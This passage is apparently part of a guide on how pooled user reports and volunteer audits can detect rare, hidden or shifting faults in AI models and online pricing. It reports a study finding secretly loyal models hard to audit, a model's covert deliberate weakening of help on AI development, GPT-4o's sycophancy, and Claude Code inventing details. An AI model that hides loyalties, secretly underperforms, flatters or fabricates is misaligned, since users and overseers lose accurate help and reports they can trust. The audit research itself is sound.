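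Some effects are too rare and too weak for any test to find. *Detection Boundary and Higher Criticism Approach for Rare and Weak Genetic Effects* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2014) describes a chart of effects by rarity and strength, divided by a curve called the detection boundary. For effects on the more common, stronger side of the curve, a good test can bring the rates of false alarms and missed effects close to zero as the data grow. On the other side, the two error rates of every test add up to nearly 100%, which is no better than ignoring the data.

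In the standard version, each of N contributors has a result that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A share N^(−β) of them are affected, and their results are higher by √(2s × ln N) on average. A larger β means fewer affected people and a larger s means a stronger effect. The boundary is

s = β − ½ for β between ½ and ¾

s = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between ¾ and 1

With 10,000 contributors, 40 affected people are detectable if the effect shifts their results by more than about 1.4 standard deviations. Detecting ten people requires a shift of about 2.1, and detecting one person requires 4.3. These figures are approximate because the theory describes the limit as N grows. If 100 or more people are affected (β below ½), even smaller shifts are detectable and a test of the average can work.

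*Unification of Rare/Weak Detection Models* (Kipnis, 2021) proves that the same kind of boundary applies to many types of data once each result is converted to a p-value, which is useful when contributors run different tests. Higher criticism works right up to the boundary. Fisher's method fails altogether in the limit when fewer than about √N contributors are affected, because noise from the others swamps their signal. Using the smallest p-value works as well as higher criticism when ten contributors in 10,000 are affected, but when 40 are affected it needs a shift of about 1.6, compared with 1.4 for higher criticism.

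The coordinator should combine a contributor's 20 answers into one p-value rather than enter 20 separate ones. *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2021) shows that if an effect that changes one of a person's results changes all of them, combining k results first makes the effect k times stronger on the scale of s, and having fewer p-values hardly matters. The same reasoning favours grouping contributors by region or account type when the coordinator suspects that one of these is the cause.

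Donoho and Kipnis also describe cases in which higher criticism fails and a pooled test succeeds, because many people are slightly affected and too few are badly affected. The running example becomes similar if the unlucky 1% see faults in 5% of their answers instead of 30%. Twenty queries barely distinguish these people from everyone else. Testing the average would take about 68,000 contributors, and counting people above any fixed number of faults would take even more. A coordinator who doesn't know which situation to expect can run both kinds of test and allow each a 2.5% false alarm rate.

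### Behaviour tied to an unknown condition

A model may misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, or only for users who fit a particular description. Among prompts that don't meet the condition, the rate of misbehaviour r is zero, so the chance of seeing it at least once, 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, is also zero however large N is. Adding contributors therefore doesn't help detect the behaviour unless some of them meet the condition.

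In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger reported that auditors can barely tell a secretly loyal model from a normal one if they don't know whom it favours.

A larger group helps only if it brings more variety, such as other languages, professions and kinds of account. If contributors send what they would have asked anyway and none of them sees the behaviour, the group can put an upper limit on how often it occurs in ordinary use by people like them. Someone who knows what triggers the behaviour could still set it off deliberately. Usually the group needs a clue about where to look, such as a leaked document, information from a former employee or a type of user that is over-represented among complaints.

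### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

One such clue came from Anthropic, which released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with a system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that within hours researchers were circulating a paragraph from the card on social media. The paragraph disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) credits Jonathon Ready with pointing it out and preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The listed subjects included pipelines for training large models and the design of AI chips, and the methods included changing the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated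 that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Critics accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Some called the policy anti-science, and others said that it protected Anthropic's lead by holding back its rivals. Anthropic didn't accept those descriptions of its motives and said that it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It added that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms what neither side disputed, that the first safeguards "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It doesn't establish which users received weakened answers or how much worse those answers were.

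Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologised. It had hidden the safeguards so that it could release the model sooner with few false positives, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower. It called the decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction itself, partly on national security grounds, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Flagged requests in the apps now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the API returns a reason when it refuses one.

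A pooled audit would have struggled to find the original policy. The policy affected 0.03% of traffic, so auditors would have needed about 10,000 ordinary queries for a 95% chance of getting even one weakened answer, and that answer would have looked like a mediocre reply to a hard question. A coordinator recruiting organisations at random would have needed at least 3,000 of them for the same chance of including an affected one. Tests of the model's identity wouldn't have helped much either, because the original text ruled out a switch to a different model and a request for a random number wouldn't have triggered the safeguard.

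Testers who already suspected the topic could have asked only about it, so the behaviour's rarity would not have been an obstacle. But they would still have needed something to compare the answers with. The safeguard was in place from launch, so there was no earlier record of the model, and Anthropic gave the version without these restrictions only to selected partners.

Now that the safeguard is visible, contributors can count how often it triggers. If the true share of flagged requests were 0.06% instead of 0.03%, a group would need about 30,000 answers to detect the difference, or 20 answers from each of 1,500 contributors. This assumes that their questions resemble ordinary traffic.

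## Complaints and reports that nobody assigned

Auditors who don't know where to look for a fault often start from complaints. People who complain have usually run into a problem while doing real work with their own accounts and questions, so their reports cover situations that a planned test misses. But auditors can't use these reports in the calculations described so far, because people who had no problem don't send reports, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

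Suppose that 50,000 people each get 20 answers a day from a model, that 2% of the answers are faulty, and that users report one fault in every 1,000. The coordinator then receives about

50,000 × 20 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 20 reports a day

The coordinator sees only the 20 reports. A model with half as many faults would produce the same number if its users reported one fault in 500. If a popular post about the fault makes people twice as likely to report it, the count doubles to 40 without any change in the model. If the fault rate rose from 2% to 3%, the count would rise only to 30, although 75 organised contributors would probably detect the change.

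Publicity also changes who reports and what they consider a fault. A post on a programming forum brings in reports from programmers. Someone who had blamed a bad answer on their own careless prompt may reread the answer and blame the model instead. A sudden rise in complaints may therefore mean that the model has got worse, that people have started talking about it, or both.

### Finding faults that nobody thought to test

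Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when users notice and investigate a system's harmful behaviour in the course of ordinary use. It usually starts when something the system does surprises one person. Others hear about it, try their own examples and argue about the cause, and sometimes the company then fixes the fault.

In one case, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping showed only the researcher. Other users then posted test images to see which faces the algorithm kept, and offered evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but people used it in ways the company hadn't anticipated.

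Everyday auditing is useful because it finds faults nobody would have thought to test for. One product team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in an image captioning system, then learned from users that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Google Translate turned Persian condolences into congratulations when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. To find that error, a tester has to read Persian and have a reason to send condolences to someone in one of those countries. Paid testers working through a researcher's tasks are unlikely to find such a fault, however many of them there are.

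Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases, but these can't show how often everyday audits reach the right conclusion. The researchers began with prominent examples and searched news and social media for more, so audits that were abandoned or identified the wrong cause were unlikely to be included. The cases also differ in how much people worked together. Twitter users could reply to each other's tests, while the Booking.com users who suspected that the site's hotel ratings were wrong had almost no way to talk to each other there. Discussion helps a group reject bad explanations quickly, but it also makes the members' reports less independent.

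### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows that reports can be used to test whether one group of users suffers more from a fault than the rest, even though they can't be used to measure how common the fault is. The method requires each group's share of all users, which the coordinator may know from another source, but not the number of people who had no problem.

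If programmers are 20% of users but send 35% of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. They may see more faults, or they may just be quicker to complain. To separate the two explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio

ρ = P(report) ÷ P(harm)

which is the number of reports per harmful event. Unfounded reports count towards it too. If ρ_G is the same ratio within a group G, then

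over-representation of G = (risk in G ÷ average risk) × (ρ_G ÷ ρ)

If a group's over-representation is at least β and its ratio is at most b times the average, its risk is therefore at least β/b times the average. For example, if the coordinator establishes an over-representation of at least 1.75 and assumes that no group over-reports by more than a factor of 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

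The conclusion depends on the assumed limit on over-reporting, which the reports can't confirm. If programmers sent twice as many reports per fault as the average user, the same 1.75 would be consistent with a risk of 0.875 times the average, meaning that they saw fewer faults than other people.

Dai and colleagues also give a formula for the share of a group that experiences harm. Let t be how often harmed members of the group send a report and f how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the average reporting rate among all users. As long as t is larger than f,

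share harmed ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half of the group has experienced harm, which would be alarming for almost any product. But people with a real grievance may be far more likely to report than this example assumes. With t = 50 and f = 0.5, the same over-representation implies only that about 2% of the group has experienced harm.

### Betting on where the next report comes from

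Reports arrive one at a time, so the coordinator needs a test that allows a look after each one. Dai and colleagues' preferred version uses e-values. The coordinator starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group. If μ is the group's share of users, each report multiplies the stake by

1 + λ × (1 − βμ) if it comes from the group

1 − λ × βμ if it comes from anyone else

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The method adjusts λ after every report, using the earlier ones.

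Suppose the coordinator tests whether programmers send more than 1.25 times their share, which would be 25% of reports. With λ = 0.5, a report from a programmer raises the stake by 37.5% and any other report lowers it by 12.5%. If programmers send exactly 25% of reports, the stake stays level on average. If they send 35%, it typically reaches $20 after about 120 reports. Testing for 1.5 times their share instead would take about 520 reports, because the true ratio of 1.75 is closer to 1.5 than to 1.25. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and retesting the same reports with higher values. Retesting this way doesn't invalidate the result.

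A coordinator who doesn't know which group to suspect can run one bet per group and raise the threshold. With 20 groups, a stake must reach $400 instead of $20. Reaching this higher threshold takes only about twice as many reports, because a winning stake grows exponentially.

### Vaccine reports from 2021

Dai and colleagues tried the test on the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database that combines voluntary reports from patients with mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. They fed the test reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order the reports arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by sex and age and used government vaccination figures to estimate each group's share of vaccinated people. The chance of any false alarm was at most 10%.

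At β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Raising β to 3 delayed the alarm for the young men to the 80th report, on April 5. When the researchers put the reports in random order, the test at β = 2 flagged some group within 100 reports about 80% of the time. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk, and Dai and colleagues think their test might have shown this with less data.

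β = 2 is based on the assumption that no group sends unfounded reports at more than twice the average rate for all reports. If that is right, over-representation above 2 means that some members of the group were really harmed.

The researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for. In early 2021, that clue would have had to come from doctors' case studies. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because testing 100 side effects instead of one would raise the threshold a hundredfold, which would take a little less than twice as many reports to reach.

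A more serious problem is that the test compares vaccinated groups with each other and not with unvaccinated people. Myocarditis is more common in young men anyway, so their over-representation alone couldn't show that the vaccine was responsible. Showing that requires a comparison with the number of cases expected without vaccination. Publicity could also have raised the group's report-to-incidence ratio, because doctors who had read about myocarditis in young vaccinated men were more likely to look for it in such patients and report it.

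### When reporting is uneven

Dai and colleagues simulated complaints about mortgages to find out what happens when people report the wrong things. They used 2019 records of about 183,000 rejected applications at three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a rejection as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. In a favourable scenario, 90% of the rejected applicants with healthy finances complained, but only 10% of those with the weakest finances did. In an unfavourable scenario, the percentages were reversed.

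At β = 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports in the favourable scenario and 403 in the unfavourable one. The groups it flagged first did have a high risk, averaging 1.70 times the overall rate in the favourable scenario and 1.65 times in the unfavourable one. At β = 1.8, the test needed about 16,400 reports in the favourable scenario and 4,600 in the unfavourable one, so worse reporting led to faster alarms at both values of β.

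In the unfavourable scenario, some groups over-reported by a factor of up to 2.7. The formula guarantees almost nothing at that level, but the method did better than the guarantee, probably because groups with many rejections overall also had many unjustified ones. Other products may not show this pattern. The simulated applicants also decided whether to complain based only on their finances, so the simulation left out other influences, such as viral posts.

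Such a post could make the test misleading. Suppose programmers see no more faults than anyone else, but a discussion on their forum makes them twice as likely to report one. Their share of reports rises from 20% to 33%, and the test for over-representation of 1.25 flags them after about 170 reports. Programmers do send more than their share of reports, but a coordinator who relied on the assumed limit of 1.25 would wrongly conclude that they see more faults.

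AI models pose two further difficulties. Governments publish figures on vaccinations and mortgages, but usually only the provider knows what share of a chatbot's users are programmers or use a particular version of the app. And if a fault affects everyone equally, no group is over-represented in the reports, so the test can't detect it.

The groups can also be non-demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, to find defective batches. A coordinator could similarly group users by software release or by the server region that answered them. This might be the most useful application to AI models, because a faulty release affects only some users, and people's readiness to complain probably differs less between releases than between demographic groups.

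### A permanent channel for reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal channel for such reports. People would report specific experiences with one named system. An administrator would continuously combine the reports to describe how the system behaves, and certain findings would trigger action. For example, a provider might withdraw an update, a hospital might warn its doctors about an AI tool, or an outside organisation might gather evidence for a lawsuit.

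Existing schemes do only part of this. AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, and programmes that reward people for finding flaws usually handle each flaw separately. The researchers know of no mainstream AI system with a public channel that meets their definition.

The researchers argue that reports need to be combined by comparing VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank it is about, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but as far as the researchers know, those patterns have not led to enforcement or legislation. The staff of VAERS, by contrast, look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way. Two databases can't prove that reports need to be combined, especially since health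 officials can act on a warning from VAERS by changing their advice on vaccines. But the comparison does show that people can answer every complaint individually without learning from them.

Who runs the reporting system also matters. A provider can check reports against its logs and fix the fault, but it can also ignore or hide the findings. An outside organisation can put pressure on the provider but sees only what people send, and many such projects close when their funding runs out. A hospital that buys an AI product falls between the two. In one case, feedback from doctors suggested that an AI tool for writing up appointments tended to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The hospital could report this to the vendor and warn its staff in the meantime.

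Even a well-run channel would receive reports mainly from people with a problem, and only from those who know about the channel and take the trouble to use it. Some people might also flood it with false reports. Dai and colleagues treat these as design problems that researchers can study only by building such channels. One open question is whether to publish running totals. Seeing that others have had the same problem may encourage people to report it, but publishing totals would also create the feedback that makes counts unreliable.

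### Three waves of complaints that had a real cause

For now, most complaints about AI models appear on social media. In the three cases below, the provider eventually confirmed that something had gone wrong.

| | GPT-4o, 2025 | Claude, 2025 | Claude Code, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users noticed | Flattery and agreement with almost anything | Worse answers, sometimes with stray foreign characters | Forgetfulness, hasty edits and poor code |
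| A cause that many suspected | A change in the system prompt | Deliberate cuts in quality at busy times | Deliberate cuts to save computing power |
| What the provider found | Several training changes that did harm in combination | Three infrastructure bugs | Three changes to the product |
| First change | April 24 | August 5 | March 4 |
| Full explanation | May 2 (8 days) | September 17 (43 days) | April 23 (50 days) |

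The GPT-4o fault was easy to confirm because it affected everybody and anyone could demonstrate it with a screenshot. Users posted examples in which ChatGPT endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

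OpenAI's systematically collected feedback favored the update. Before the release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. Those ratings had a known denominator, unlike the angry posts, but they were worse evidence because they measured whether people enjoyed an answer, and people often enjoy flattery.

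Outsiders were less successful at identifying the cause. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* passed on a suggestion that a new system prompt might be to blame. But the prompt change OpenAI describes was a quick repair, and the company's early assessment was that several training changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone.

Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit reports from about the same time of people who had developed delusions over weeks of using ChatGPT. National magazines covered those stories, but no comparably decisive response followed. The problem was harder to fix than a bad update. The researchers also suspect that long personal stories are less persuasive evidence of a general fault than thousands of similar screenshots, which would mean that informal auditing favours faults that are easy to show in a post.

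The Claude bugs of August and September 2025 were harder to recognise because they affected different people in different ways. According to Anthropic's postmortem that September, one bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people got much worse service than others. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third made the model pick the wrong words.

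Users were right that quality had fallen, and complaints rose sharply when the traffic change made the first bug worse. Anthropic noticed the increase but didn't connect it to the traffic change, which had seemed ordinary. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations behind the complaints. The company denied suspicions that it lowers quality when demand is high. Users can't tell a deliberate cut from a routing error, because both produce bad answers only some of the time.

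### The logs of one Claude Code user

The complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026 included Stella Laurenzo's unusually detailed analysis of logs from real programming work. Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, analysed 6,852 session files with 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool uses, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

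In the logs, Claude appeared to have stopped studying the code before changing it. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times it read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that caught the model stopping too early or avoiding responsibility had never triggered before March 8, but then triggered about ten times a day through the end of the month.

Logs like these are closer to test results than to complaints because they include the sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also allow comparison with earlier work of the same kind. But these logs came from one working environment, and Laurenzo presumably examined them because something already seemed wrong. Few other users could have repeated the analysis. Claude Code deletes old logs by default, according to a Hacker News commenter who claimed to have written the report, so most people could rely only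 on memory.

The analysis estimated that the depth of the model's reasoning had dropped by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the company had only hidden the reasoning from users, so the stored logs no longer contained it. But he acknowledged that the model had been setting the length of its own reasoning since February 9, and that the company had lowered the default effort level in early March.

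Several people objected that they had set the effort to high and still got bad results. In a later comment, bcherny reported on five transcripts that a user had sent in. Every request had used high effort, so the new default wasn't the cause in those sessions, which thousands of general complaints could not have established. In the turns where the model had made up details such as a version number, it had done no reasoning.

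*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a similar objection from a research manager at Microsoft, who reported two weeks of sloppy results with the effort set to maximum. The article appeared on April 14, so those two weeks overlapped with the bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning until Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

The April postmortem confirmed that the product had got worse. It also linked two complaints that had seemed unrelated. Anthropic believes the bug that made Claude forgetful also made people use up their allowances faster, because each request had to reprocess text that the system would otherwise have stored.

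InfoQ concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three causes, although the postmortem doesn't verify every claim. The three causes don't explain the decline in late February, which came before all of them. Hidden reasoning may explain part of that decline, and the model's new ability to decide how long to think may explain the rest, but the postmortem doesn't mention either as a cause.

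Users went furthest beyond their evidence when they guessed at Anthropic's motive. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), much of the speculation was that Anthropic had weakened Claude to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model. Anthropic denied this, and found no fault in the API. The suspicion had some truth to it, because the lower effort level reduced computation. Clearing old reasoning was also meant to save some processing when a user resumed an idle session, but the bug probably made later requests take more processing instead. Anthropic says it made both changes to shorten delays for users, and users could not tell from their logs, however many they pooled, whether it also wanted to save money.

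The delay also hurt users. Fortune reports that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response and that several had cancelled their subscriptions. The explanation took a long time partly because the causes overlapped. Anthropic reversed the effort change after 34 days, fixed the memory bug after 15 and withdrew the instruction to keep answers short after four, but explained all three together a few days later.

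In all three cases, users were right that something had changed but often wrong about why. These cases don't show how often complaints are right. They became well known because the provider confirmed them, and no one keeps a list of the waves of complaints that turned out to have no cause.

### A Gemini poll and a tracker that found nothing

The wave of complaints about Google's Gemini in the autumn of 2026 is an example of evidence from users before anyone has confirmed a fault. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) describes a poll in which the technology site Android Authority asked readers whether they felt Gemini had got worse in recent months. Of more than 1,200 votes, over 60% were yes, just under 20% were no, 14.6% were unsure, and 5.6% were from people who didn't use Gemini.

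Readers chose whether to vote in the poll, so the margin of error for a random sample of 1,200 people, about three percentage points, means little for its 60% result. If only 30% of readers thought Gemini had got worse, but they were three and a half times as likely to vote as everyone else, the poll would still have shown 60%. The site ran the poll after reporting complaints on Reddit that Gemini was getting "dumber", so dissatisfied users had a reason to take part. None of the four answers allowed readers to say Gemini had improved.

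Five days later, on November 8, AI Stupid Level's public tracker, *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*, reported that none of the three Gemini models it follows was below its recent baseline and that no detector had fired. The tracker gives the models fixed coding tasks every four hours, and reasoning and tool-use tasks once a day. Each detector adds up how far the daily scores fall below their running average, after subtracting a small tolerance. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a lasting decline accumulates until it triggers an alarm.

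Both findings can be true because the poll and the tracker cover different things. The poll asked about Gemini as people experience it in a phone assistant and many other Google products. The tracker tests models through the API on tasks that a program can mark, so it would probably miss an assistant that misunderstands a spoken request or an app that gives shorter answers than it used to. API tests would have missed the faults in Claude Code for the same reason.

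The periods also differ. Voters were thinking of "recent months", and one reader said that Gemini had last been good in December 2025. The tracker compares each model with its own recent scores and starts a new baseline whenever it changes a set of tasks. If a model got worse before the current baseline began, the baseline already includes the lower quality.

People's standards may also have changed. The same reader compared Gemini unfavourably with Claude Code, which they used every day at work. An assistant that hasn't changed can seem worse to someone who has become used to a better one. That person can truthfully tell the poll that the assistant seems worse, even though the tracker correctly shows no change.

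Whether a detector raises an alarm also depends on how small a decline it can detect, as with MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code. AI Stupid Level also runs a faster hourly check, which raises an alarm when a score falls by at least 12 points. In a replay of past data, this check caught an artificial drop from 100 to 50 in all 22 attempts. This suggests the check would catch a collapse, but it is little evidence of whether it would catch a decline of three or four points.

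The poll is therefore weak evidence that Gemini has got worse, and the tracker is weak evidence that the app hasn't. A better test would have graders compare answers saved from the Gemini app several months ago with new answers to the same questions from the same kind of account, without telling them which were which.

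## Organising volunteers to run a joint test

The Gemini poll collected impressions, and the tracker did not test the app that people were complaining about. Volunteers could have provided the missing evidence by asking the app the same questions at the same time and saving the answers. In 2025, 437 people did something similar with grocery prices, and many of their study's strengths and flaws also apply to tests of language models.

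### The same cart at the same time

Instacart is a US company that delivers groceries from other companies' stores. In September 2025 the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, together with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union, tested whether Instacart showed different people different prices. Volunteers joined an hour-long video call, chose the same store in the app and put the same 18 to 20 products in their carts, without buying anything. At the end they sent in screenshots and answered a survey about themselves. The team ran four such tests, two at Safeway stores and two at Target stores. For a fifth test, people met in a conference room, so that differences in location couldn't explain differences in price, and the results looked the same as in the other four.

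Of the products tested, 74% had more than one price. For those products the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and at most 23%. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. The price of a whole cart differed by about 7%.

One shopper could not have seen any of this, because someone who sees eggs at $4.79 has no second price to compare with. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". Two shoppers might have been enough to show that prices differed. At a Safeway in Seattle, 8% of the volunteers saw a box of crackers at $3.99, 8% at $4.31, 22% at $4.69 and 62% at $4.89, so two volunteers picked at random would have seen different prices 55% of the time.

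Finding the rest of the pattern takes more people. A test needs 36 volunteers for a 95% chance that at least one sees a price shown to 8% of shoppers. The online tests had about 45 usable submissions each, but the one in the conference room had only 14, which left a 31% chance of missing such a price. With more volunteers, the tests also showed that prices came in sets. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all the shoppers fell into seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. If Instacart had randomised each product's price separately, almost no two carts would have matched.

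The study's researchers could use submissions from only 193 of the 437 people who sent something in. Some people had trouble with the screenshots, and others had chosen the wrong store, two boxes of pasta instead of one, or an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one. The researchers could catch these mistakes because they had the screenshots. If volunteers had only typed in a price, the larger box of Cheerios would have looked like a price difference. An audit that needs 70 complete batches and loses the same share of submissions should recruit about 160 people.

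The screenshots also showed the whole listing. At one store everybody paid $3.99 for a box of saltines, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69.

### What the volunteers could not find out

Instacart replied that these were short, randomised tests, in which some customers temporarily saw a slightly higher price than before and others a slightly lower one, and that it used no personal data to set prices. The volunteers couldn't check this directly, but the survey gave some indirect evidence for it, because age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart didn't explain the price differences to a statistically significant degree.

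That makes it unlikely that any of these traits accounted for most of the variation, but the study could have missed smaller effects. The team asked about shopping history only in the two Target tests. If those had about 90 usable submissions, half of them from people who had used Instacart before, the two halves' average bills would have had to differ by about $1.25 on an $85 cart for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The survey also couldn't rule out traits it didn't ask about. The study therefore shows that people got different prices, but not why any particular person got the price they did.

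The investigators went somewhat further than their data in places. Instacart said that most customers see the standard price. In *Same Cart, Different Price*, a summary for a United Nations working group, Gardner and Gedye (2026) respond that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. But that figure comes from one store in Seattle, and in Saint Paul about a quarter of shoppers got the lowest total. The figure also doesn't contradict Instacart's statement, because if most people see the standard price and a few see a discount, most people pay more than the lowest price. The team would have needed a record of prices from before the tests to find out which price was standard.

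The best-known figure, an extra $1,200 a year for a household of four, is the weakest. It is 7% of what Instacart estimates such a household spends on groceries in a year. A family would pay that much more only if it were in the most expensive group on every shopping trip and the family it was compared with were always in the cheapest. Instacart called the figure "completely wrong", and it had a good argument, since nobody had followed the same shoppers over time, but that argument doesn't affect the 74% figure.

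The study came out on December 9, 2025, and on December 22 Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. It said that two families shopping at the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. Retailers had been able to buy the testing service since 2023, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), and the company declined to say how many customers it had affected. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that tests of promotions and discounts continue.

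Regulators can make a company explain how it sets prices, which volunteers can't do. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Instacart and Target, to document the inputs and tools they use (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). This is a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law. The companies have 45 days from receiving the order to respond, so their answers should arrive around mid-December.

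### From prices to answers

Two prices for the same eggs at the same moment prove that a difference exists, provided that nobody made a mistake, but a language model can give different answers to users it treats identically. If a model advises people to take a certain loan 60% of the time and advises against it 40% of the time, two such users will get opposite advice in 48% of cases. To show that the model treats two kinds of account differently, a group has to compare how often each kind gets the same advice. If the model recommends the loan to one kind 60% of the time and to the other 40%, the group needs about 97 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

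The comparison also works only if everything else is the same, or if contributors at least record what differed. With groceries, that meant the store, the product and the time. With a chatbot, there are more things to keep the same, and several recent projects show what can go wrong.

Contributors have to send the exact prompt, including any text placed before it. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of news questions. In the published examples, the broadcaster added a request to use its own reporting, such as "Use sources from NRK.no where possible". This suited broadcasters who wanted to know how assistants treat their journalism, but the results are less informative about the answers most people get, since few add such a request.

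The record should name the product as well as the model. The broadcasters used the free consumer versions, and an API test of the same models might have given different results. Contributors should also note the settings, such as the reasoning effort and whether web search was on, and save the full answer, because the model may not be available later. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in its own experiments could no longer be queried.

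The coordinator needs to decide, based on the claim being tested, whether volunteers should use fresh accounts or their existing ones. Many chatbots carry information over from earlier conversations, so two people who type the same words may be sending different prompts. A fresh account with memory switched off gives a cleaner test of the model. An account that somebody has used for a year gives a better idea of the responses that person normally gets, but the coordinator can't easily tell whether the model is treating people differently or responding to their different histories.

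When a test is run matters even if nobody has announced a new release. Fact checkers at Full Fact, a British charity, asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated answers to 22 of them by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers were mostly reliable but some changed materially over time, so groups testing on different days could reach different conclusions. Some chatbots also presented rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so a grader may need to know the user's assumed location.

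In the broadcasters' study, journalists from each organisation graded the answers to their own organisation's questions. If assistants did worse in one country than in another, the cause could be the language, the available news or stricter journalists. Automatic graders can also be more reliable for some answers than for others. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and used software to flag answers that treated them as real. A separate AI rater agreed with 87% of the flags in a representative sample but only 68% in a deliberately difficult one. If the grader's reliability differed that much between two groups of users, each with 100 flagged answers, the groups would look identical even though one had 87 real faults and the other 68. The coordinator should therefore check the grader separately in each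 group that the audit compares.

### Dividing the queries

Once the procedure is fixed, someone has to decide who asks what. In at least one common case, careful coordination does no better than letting everyone work alone and share the results afterwards.

*Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) studies auditors who test the same system for different kinds of unfairness. For example, one might compare men with women while another compares older people with younger ones. Each auditor has a fixed number of queries to estimate the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

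An auditor can draw queries at random or send the same number for each group (stratified sampling). Suppose one of two groups makes up 10% of the population and the auditor has 100 queries. Random sampling gives about 10 from the small group and 90 from the large one, while stratified sampling gives 50 from each. If answers vary about equally in both groups, the equal split makes the error in the estimated gap between them 40% smaller. The researchers also tried Neyman sampling, which allocates queries to make the estimate as precise as possible. It requires knowing in advance how much the answers vary in each group, which an auditor normally doesn't, and in the experiments it was hardly better than the equal split.

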